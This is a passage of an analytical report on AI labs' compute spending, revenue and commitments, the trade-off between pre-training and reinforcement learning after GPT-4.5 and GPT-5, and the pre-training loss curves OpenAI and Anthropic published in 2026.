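| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the earlier period and 27% in the later one. So Anthropic shifted its compute towards research while OpenAI shifted towards serving customers, although Anthropic's "internal use" also includes staff using Claude for their daily work.

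The prospectus does not separate final runs from experiments, but the cost formula allows a rough estimate. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. At Denain and Wu's prices, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $120 million to $560 million, or 2% to 9% of what Anthropic spent on research and internal use in six months. The true share could be much higher, because Anthropic released several models, uses different chips and spends heavily on RL. Still, the pattern at the other three companies probably holds for Anthropic too.

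Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. He estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

Anthropic's future commitments are larger still, though the totals reported in the press measure different things. The $518 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* came from a leaked draft of the filing and covered deals with six partners. The filed version left the total blank, so the press added up the deals named in it and reached roughly $800 billion. When Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, it gave its own total of about $895 billion, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That total excludes the $125 billion to $150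 billion Anthropic plans to spend on further Google chips and over $20 billion for AMD chips, because those deals fix no dollar amount. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that some commitments run as late as 2045.

*AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the contracts are meant to give Anthropic 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 by 2028, which would be over ten times its 2025 capacity.

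### When revenue falls short

Cancelling a training run would free some of Anthropic's chips but would not reduce its bill, because it owes fixed minimum payments to Amazon, Microsoft and Google and can leave its Broadcom leases only after a default. A lab that rented chips by the hour could save money by cancelling a run.

This has an odd consequence. If customers buy less than Anthropic expected, the spare chips cost nothing extra to use, so the researchers may at first get more compute. Anthropic could also cut prices to fill the machines, because any sale brings in more than an idle chip does. (A lab that pauses a run for safety reasons faces the same bills, but it can at least put the chips to other work.)

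If its revenue fell short, the first large cost Anthropic could cut is the SpaceXAI contract for Nvidia chips, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can end the contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. If it still fell short after that, it would have to spend its cash, raise more, or stop signing contracts for later years. A revenue shortfall in 2027 might therefore mostly hurt the training runs of 2029.

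Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. If sales stopped growing, its revenue over a year would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in that year, and it would still have salaries to pay. But it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the money from its listing. Digitec calculates in *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* that revenue would reach about $200 billion over the next four quarters if it kept growing at 47% a quarter, though Digitec expects slower growth. The later years look harder, since Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered.

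The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* reports a larger example of the risk, which Amodei gave in February 2026. If he bought $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a forecast that gets the growth right but expects it one year too early overestimates revenue tenfold. Amodei thought AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners could be a few years away or less, but he would not buy compute as if that were certain, because he did not know how quickly such ability would turn into sales.

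Buying too little compute is also expensive. In the third quarter, demand exceeded what Anthropic had reserved, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at well above its usual rates. Compute and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, and the company went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. A $2 billion charge for matching donations explains the loss, but not the rise in compute costs. Kim concludes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Sam Altman was right to buy aggressively. On the evidence so far, Amodei's caution looks defensible even if his forecast was too low. Buying too little has reduced Anthropic's profit and probably lost it some customers, but buying far too much could have bankrupted the company.

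### How long a run should last

A lab can also do more training with the chips it has by running them for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

This cannot go on indefinitely. Suppose a lab wants a model finished by a certain date. A longer run performs more operations, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and older methods. Epoch estimates that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance. A lab that starts a year later therefore gets about 4.05 times as much from each month of training. Among runs that finish on the same date, the value of one lasting t years is proportional to

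t ÷ 4.05^t

| Length of run | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Epoch estimates that the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's run, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, though it could happen at any time from August 2025 to September 2029. A lab loses little by stopping at six months or continuing for a year. Faster progress would shorten the best run, to less than six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year.

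Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The compute in the largest runs has been growing roughly 4 to 5 times a year, and without the factor of 1.4 from longer runs, it would grow 2.9 to 3.6 times a year. To make up the difference, a lab would have to put more chips on each run, by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several of them. But the lab also needs those chips to serve customers and run its own experiments.

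### Revenue, compute and the next model

Investors have paid for much of the labs' compute, though competition between labs is often described as a loop in which revenue pays for compute, compute produces a better model, and the better model brings in more revenue. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.3 billion on computing, according to figures quoted by Mowshowitz. By June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held most of that money. Revenue matters partly because it leads investors and suppliers to expect more of it.

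Anthropic reserves chips long in advance, and once they arrive, it still has to run experiments, pre-training and RL before it can release a model. A compute contract based on this year's sales therefore mainly helps models released one or two years later.

A lab can lose sales within a quarter that it was counting on to pay for capacity ordered more than a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz blames on people disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rose tenfold between early August and the autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

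Labs could earn more today by moving chips from research to serving customers. Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, argues that they resist this because it would mean admitting that better models are no longer worth the investment. If a lab's revenue grows tenfold a year and its compute only threefold, he writes, it must raise its margins, pay more for compute and charge customers accordingly, or use a larger share of its chips to serve customers. In July 2026 he thought all three were happening.

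Anthropic's accounts support him on margins but not on the share of compute spending that goes to paying customers. That share fell between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while revenue rose fourteenfold and revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose from $1.14 to $6.84. Compute prices are rising too. Dwarkesh cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the going rate for short rentals.

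Part of the money also goes to competitors. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and develop rival models, and Amazon and Google are also investors. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' cloud businesses.

### Room to grow, and what comes after

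For now, leading labs can expand faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers in the table above probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, scientific work and other uses.

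The estimate depends on how long new chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million were. Epoch's later medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. Their share was therefore probably less than half, but it may have been slightly more.

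If the top two labs hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI is by then dramatically speeding up the whole economy. Progress would continue even if spending stayed level, because that spending would still add new and better chips each year and labs can improve their methods with a fixed amount of compute.

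Capital expenditure has since risen faster than Epoch assumed. In May, Epoch expected the largest cloud companies to keep increasing it by about 70% a year. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. But all except Microsoft now spend more on capital expenditure than their operations bring in, so they need outside capital to continue.

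Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic as a test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for Anthropic, which has had no trouble raising money. The conclusion is less reassuring for 2028 and later, when suppliers would have to double already enormous budgets and several labs may want the same investors. Forecasters who extend the recent growth in training compute into those years assume an economic change as well as a technical trend.

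### Does scale protect the leaders?

Revenue is the strongest evidence of the difference in scale. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. With so much less revenue, they can hardly buy as much compute.

Yet Z.ai is only months behind the leading labs in cyber skills. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one whose parameters are published for anyone to run) on Epoch's index of those skills, and it matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Cyber skills may not be typical of other abilities. But Z.ai's R&D compute budget was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's in the periods that Denain and Wu compared, so a follower can evidently stay close for much less money.

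A half-year lead makes commercial sense if it earns enough to pay for itself. Anthropic's lead did in the first half of 2026. After the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, the company kept about 66% of its revenue, or $10.7 billion. It spent roughly $5.9 billion of that on training, research and internal use, which left nearly $5 billion for salaries and everything else.

This works only while customers pay a large premium for the best model available. Large technology firms have already been pushing their staff towards in-house tools, and companies of all kinds have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI. If more buyers decide that last spring's level of ability is good enough, they can buy it from a follower, and the leader will still owe money for chips it ordered expecting them to keep paying for the best model.

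Owning chips doesn't guarantee a good model either. SpaceXAI built some of the largest data centres in the industry, then rented all of one and part of another to Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve.

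## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a larger run followed by a smaller one

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. It withdrew the model from its API in July and released GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier whole-number GPT had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Many people concluded that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. Others thought OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute while it waited for more chips.

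### The large runs of 2024

Doubts about large runs became public in November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, as Understanding AI recounts. Bloomberg then reported similar trouble elsewhere. Its sources said Google's next Gemini was "not living up to internal expectations", as quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Anonymous Anthropic employees said Claude 3.5 Opus had not performed as well as it should have for its size and cost, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*.

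SemiAnalysis's *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) gave a rival explanation, that Anthropic was using Opus to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A large model can improve a smaller one in two ways. It can write training data. For a programming task, it produces many solutions, and the lab trains the small model on those that pass automated tests. Where no test exists, the large model can judge the small one's answers. The lab discards much of the generated text, so the process takes a lot of compute. But the lab only has to do this once, whereas a large model uses more compute than a small one every time a customer uses it.

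Understanding AI pointed out that both accounts could be true. Everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained the model and held it back. If it had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have sold it at a profitable price, since OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model. It is reasonable to infer that the model was not dramatically better, but Anthropic's results never became public. In Orion's case, outsiders eventually saw what a larger run had produced.

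### GPT-4.5 goes on sale

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented the model as a step forward in scaling up pre-training and stressed that it worked without chain-of-thought reasoning.

GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. GPT-4's leaked chip count and training time imply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26. *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* compares GPT-4.5 with two Chinese models, which implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. These are outsiders' estimates, but both are well below 10^27.

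Even so, OpenAI had no single cluster large enough for the GPT-4.5 run. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said his team had to spread the run over several clusters, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI researchers also said they had trained GPT-4.5 partly on data from smaller models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, so smaller models can supply training data too.

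The larger run improved the model's factual knowledge considerably. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and 47% for o1, its first reasoning model. Testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question.

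But GPT-4.5 was weaker at the tasks customers were paying for. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025).

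It was also very expensive. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, compared its launch prices with those of OpenAI's other models, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 75.00 | 150.00 |
| o1 | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |

A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer cost 15 cents on GPT-4.5 and 0.75 cents on GPT-4o. Prices may not reflect what the models cost to run, but OpenAI also called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025).

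In April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, priced at $2 per million input tokens. OpenAI (2025) said it matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many key capabilities at much lower cost and with less delay, and that the company would therefore turn GPT-4.5 off for developers on 14 July. Some developers were upset. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* cites a post by one who said GPT-4.5 was among his favourite models.

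### Did the scaling law fail?

The word "disappointing" covered two different complaints. A large run can perform worse than predicted from smaller runs, or it can perform as predicted and still not be worth the money.

tmychow tested the first complaint using Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text-only models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so they differ mainly in compute and hardly at all in method. A curve fitted to their benchmark scores shows how much a tenfold increase in pre-training compute should help. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was on this curve or slightly above it.

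That counts against the claim that scaling had stopped working, but it is a weaker result for OpenAI than it looks. Almost two years passed between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, as Epoch estimates, GPT-4.5 should have gained nearly as much from better methods as from the extra compute. A model that improved only as much as the extra compute predicts gained little from those two years of research. SemiAnalysis later wrote that OpenAI had "fixed their pretraining problems", which suggests that some of the disappointment was specific to OpenAI.

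The second complaint is easier to support. Ten times the compute lowers the loss only slightly, as scaling laws predict, and the extra compute made GPT-4.5 better at recalling facts but not the best at coding.

### A dollar of RL against a dollar of pre-training

Estimates of GPT-5's training compute also come from outside OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) states that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model. If so, OpenAI did no new pre-training run for GPT-5 and improved its flagship models for 18 months through later training alone.

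Epoch explains the choice as a calculation at the margin. Until 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Then they learned to train reasoning models with RL, and tripling the compute for this later stage became at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Suppose a lab spends $200 million on pre-training, and that tripling either stage improves the model equally:

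| Spent on RL so far | Cost of tripling RL | Increase in total training cost | Cost of tripling pre-training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $4 million | 2% | $400 million |
| $20 million | $40 million | 18% | $400 million |
| $200 million | $400 million | 100% | $400 million |

In the first row, a dollar spent on RL does as much as a hundred dollars spent on pre-training. By the last row, RL no longer has this advantage. Epoch cites an estimate that labs are multiplying their RL compute by ten every four months. At that rate, a lab would move from the first row to the last in eight months.

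Epoch also estimates that the new methods let a lab match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A lab could then match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to finish for $22 million in all. These amounts are illustrative, and the saving depends on the benchmark. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4.

The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

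### Why not do both?

The calculation explains why OpenAI put additional spending into RL, but not why it dropped GPT-4.5, its largest base model, instead of applying the same RL to it.

Epoch argues that using RL on a larger model would have taken too long. In RL, the model attempts each task many times, and a larger model needs more time and compute for each attempt. Experiments are also slower and more expensive, and OpenAI would have needed many of them because the methods were new. It also lacked enough good tasks to train on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

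Epoch is less sure that OpenAI was trying to keep serving costs down, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a cheap one. But distillation also takes time, which OpenAI was short of. GPT-4.5's input price was 30 times GPT-4o's, so serving costs very likely played some part in OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT's default model.

The chip shortage ruled out pre-training a much larger model. By Transformer's calculation, a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed about 800,000 H100 chips for three months. Even a run about half that size, at 10^27 FLOP, was impractical. By You's estimate, it would have used half of OpenAI's GPUs, but at 35% of peak speed, a 90-day run of that size takes about 370,000 H100s, which is closer to three-quarters of OpenAI's GPUs.

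OpenAI could not have sustained its old pace of releasing a model with 100 times the compute every two years in any case. That requires growing capacity tenfold a year, which You considers unrealistic. A release every three years requires nearly fivefold growth a year, which he thinks might be feasible. On that schedule, a full successor to GPT-4 would have been due in 2026.

### How RL scales

Labs increased RL compute very quickly from a small base. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used only 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's RL as for its pre-training. OpenAI used over ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI reported a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that RL compute had matched pre-training compute.

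The figures for DeepSeek and the two jumps come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who also ran the first large controlled study of how RL scales. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for an hour), mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, had the model try each one 16 times at regular points in training, and fitted this curve to its pass rate:

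R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The best recipe had a pass-rate ceiling of 0.61. Suppose a model with this ceiling starts at 0.21, reaches the halfway point after 4,000 GPU-hours and has a B of 2. Its pass rate is 0.41 at 4,000 hours, 0.53 at 8,000 and 0.59 at 16,000, so the first doubling adds 0.12 and the second adds 0.06. Further compute can add at most about 0.02.

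Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, extrapolated to 100,000, and found that the model closely followed the prediction. Until then, RL had lacked anything like the scaling laws that labs used to plan pre-training. However, the method that looks best in a small test may not stay ahead, because different methods have different ceilings. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

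A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in more than size, but the result suggests that RL and pre-training complement each other. A lab that has used up the easy gains from RL on one base model has a new reason to pay for a better one.

The study is small by the standards of leading labs, and its forecasts are for problems like those in the training set. It also doesn't show how to divide a budget between pre-training and RL, which is what a lab most needs to know.

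RL needs suitable tasks as well as compute, and labs have to build most of those tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website for a model to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. They also describe an automated project that started with 450,000 code changes from the software site GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable programming tasks.

### Ord's objection and the replies

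Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the gains from RL were a poor substitute for those from pre-training. He wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the most important trend in modern AI, the growth of training compute, had ended. Inference means running a finished model, and a lab scales it up by letting the model write a longer chain of thought before it answers.

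Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lays out and disputes his argument, which has two parts. One is that RL helps mainly by teaching a model to use longer outputs well. The user pays for the extra length on every task, whereas a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers.

The other is that RL itself scales badly. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. They showed that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the slope. At half the slope, the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in compute, so Ord concluded that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. OpenAI's training curve for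 o3, and its comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5, broadly fit this.

Epoch replies that the evidence is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few data points. The estimate is sensitive to small differences in how the charts are read. If 100 times more RL compute adds 30 points, a gain of 60 points takes 10,000 times more. If it adds 33, as the rounded readings imply, the same gain takes about 4,300 times more. Both increases are enormous, so this difference alone does not show that RL scales well.

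Better algorithms might make RL improve faster with compute. The best recipe in Khatri's study improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a widely used older method, although the study was done at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make its RL efficient while RL was a small part of its training costs. Ord's slope may therefore describe an early method more than RL in general.

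Epoch also thinks the burden on users is temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5 to 10 times a year. It concedes that benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of small distilled models, which are more brittle in other uses.

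Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to how Ord counts the cost. Suppose a model does a job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does a $1,000 job for $50. The bill has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 5% as much as the person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts only a rise in that percentage as inference scaling. The percentage can't rise for long before the model costs more than the person, but models can keep taking on longer jobs at a constant percentage. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this sustainable kind, but its charts use made-up data, so this remains a conjecture.

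Ord's argument is strongest as a warning about RL on a fixed base model. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and both Ord's slope and Khatri's ceilings suggest that the lab would get less improvement for the money than before. Progress could still continue if pre-training can start improving again.

### Two readings, and how they fared

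By late 2025, people disagreed about whether larger pre-training runs still produced worthwhile gains. The evidence that they didn't was the reports from three labs, how briefly GPT-4.5 was available, and Grok 4, which Transformer describes as no clear improvement on smaller rivals despite record amounts of pre-training data.

On the other reading, larger pre-training runs were only delayed. McGrew wrote that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", meaning the point at which each further gain of the same size from RL takes ten times as much compute as the last. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, said that the data centres for a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute took time to build. Willison (2024) quotes a warning that industry insiders have a commercial incentive to talk up scaling. That warning applies less here, because both men had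 left OpenAI and an outsider, You, reached a similar view.

Scaling up pre-training continued to bring returns, contrary to what the pessimists expected. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had all gained significantly from it, and OpenAI's own pre-training loss fell again later that year. OpenAI also had enough hardware for a 10^27 FLOP run. Epoch estimates that its compute was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the run would have taken 370,000, or about a fifth of them.

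Other predictions from the optimists are harder to check. Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, but a lower loss can't confirm this, because better methods also lower the loss. Epoch also expected RL's rapid growth to last little more than a year. RL had not caught up with pre-training at every lab. Kourabi and Patel estimated that later training used probably under 5% as much compute as pre-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and around 5% for the Chinese Qwen models. Those labs could still improve their models with small amounts of RL compute while they were scaling pre-training. McGrew's account, in which labs wait until RL gains require a lot of compute before scaling pre-training, therefore fits OpenAI better than Google.

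You predicted that nobody would do a new 10^27 FLOP pre-training run until 2027. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic are consistent with that, since most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models also took less compute than every estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew from developers in 2025.

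## The pre-training loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Anthropic published a curve for Claude twelve days later. Until then, outsiders had to judge pre-training from finished models, whose abilities also depend heavily on RL. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed between early 2023 and late 2025, then fell quickly in 2026.

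### What OpenAI's curve looks like

OpenAI tested every base model on the same held-out set of code from its own codebase, the measure it relies on most to judge pre-training progress. Jakub Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data makes their performance on code a poor guide to their other abilities.

The table combines the losses in Pachocki's text with the losses for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 that IT之家 took from Jared Kaplan's reply for Anthropic.

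| Model | Loss | Ability Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | |
| o3 | 0.902 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | A series of groundbreaking results |
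| Level Pachocki expects next | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities that he cannot yet name |

The last row includes a loss of 0.693, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2. A model with that loss would, on average, be as uncertain about the next token of OpenAI's code as someone guessing a coin toss.

Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, so the table is weak evidence that a given loss produces a given ability. thezvi accepts that the mathematical results came with the model that reached a loss of 0.76, but doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused them, because labs improve everything about their models over time. The middle rows support this doubt, since OpenAI's reasoning models could do far more than GPT-4 at almost the same loss.

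The near-equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit Kourabi and Patel's claim that the three share a base model. thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and puts GPT-5.5 at about the level of GPT-4.5. On that reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pre-training, and pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

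The figures also give a new way to check whether GPT-4.5's loss fell as much as its extra compute predicts. It used roughly ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and its loss was 0.034 lower. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor (the loss that no model can remove). The floor for this code is at most 0.76, because OpenAI has trained a model that reached that level. GPT-4's loss was therefore at least 0.15 above the floor, and GPT-4.5's loss should have been at least 0.05 lower than GPT-4's.

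So GPT-4.5 seems to have gained less than the formula predicts, even before counting two years of better methods. This fits SemiAnalysis's remark that OpenAI had pre-training problems to fix. But the formula comes from different text, and a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may hide part of the gain.

### METR's two-part fit

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. On the first line, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026, it falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so the steep line does not depend on it.

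The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to date the next level on Pachocki's list. Starting from 0.76:

| Target loss | Further fall | Time at 0.022 a year | Time at 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.06 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |
| 0.69 | 0.07 | 3.2 years | 5.4 months |
| 0.68 | 0.08 | 3.6 years | 6.2 months |

Neither rate is a safe basis for a forecast. The slower one averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, and GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That took less than fifteen months, so the rate was at least 0.06 a year. Over the next two years, up to o3, the loss fell by only 0.008. The "seven times faster" figure therefore compares the rapid fall of 2026 with an average of an earlier rapid fall and a long period of little change.

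Another estimate comes from averaging over both the pause and the recovery. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model with a loss of 0.76 by November 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in three years and eight months, or about 0.04 a year. At that rate, a further fall of 0.07 takes about 20 months. This is the more sensible estimate if OpenAI spent 2026 catching up, but it is too long if OpenAI has permanently sped up its pre-training research.

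The fit also relies on only the 13 losses OpenAI published, while its two joined lines have four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break). Several of the models probably share a base, so together they count as little more than one observation. The dates on the chart are mostly release dates, so a base model that OpenAI finished in 2024 and kept using appears again each time the company releases a new model built on it.

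The loss can't keep falling in a straight line for long. At 0.156 a year, it would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

### Why the loss fell faster

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

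The scaling laws show why the shape of the curve needs an explanation at all. Call the loss above the floor R. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, then after t years

R = R₀ × g^(−bt)

where R₀ is the starting value and b is about 0.18 by the corrected Chinchilla constants. R shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller and smaller. When the fall gets larger instead, either effective compute has started growing faster or the measurement has changed.

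Effective compute could have grown faster simply because OpenAI had not been increasing it before. The table uses the same formula to calculate the increase in effective compute needed to get from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76. The answer depends on the floor, which Pachocki says is unknown.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4o's loss above the floor | Loss above the floor at 0.76 | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
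| 0.40 | 0.504 | 0.360 | about 7 times |
| 0.60 | 0.304 | 0.160 | about 37 times |
| 0.68 | 0.224 | 0.080 | about 320 times |

Epoch estimates that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year and that the compute in the largest runs grows 4 to 5 times a year. Together, these rates would multiply effective compute by 400 to 700 between OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and October 2026. That is more than enough even with a floor of 0.68, and Pachocki must think the floor is no higher than that if he expects models to reach it.

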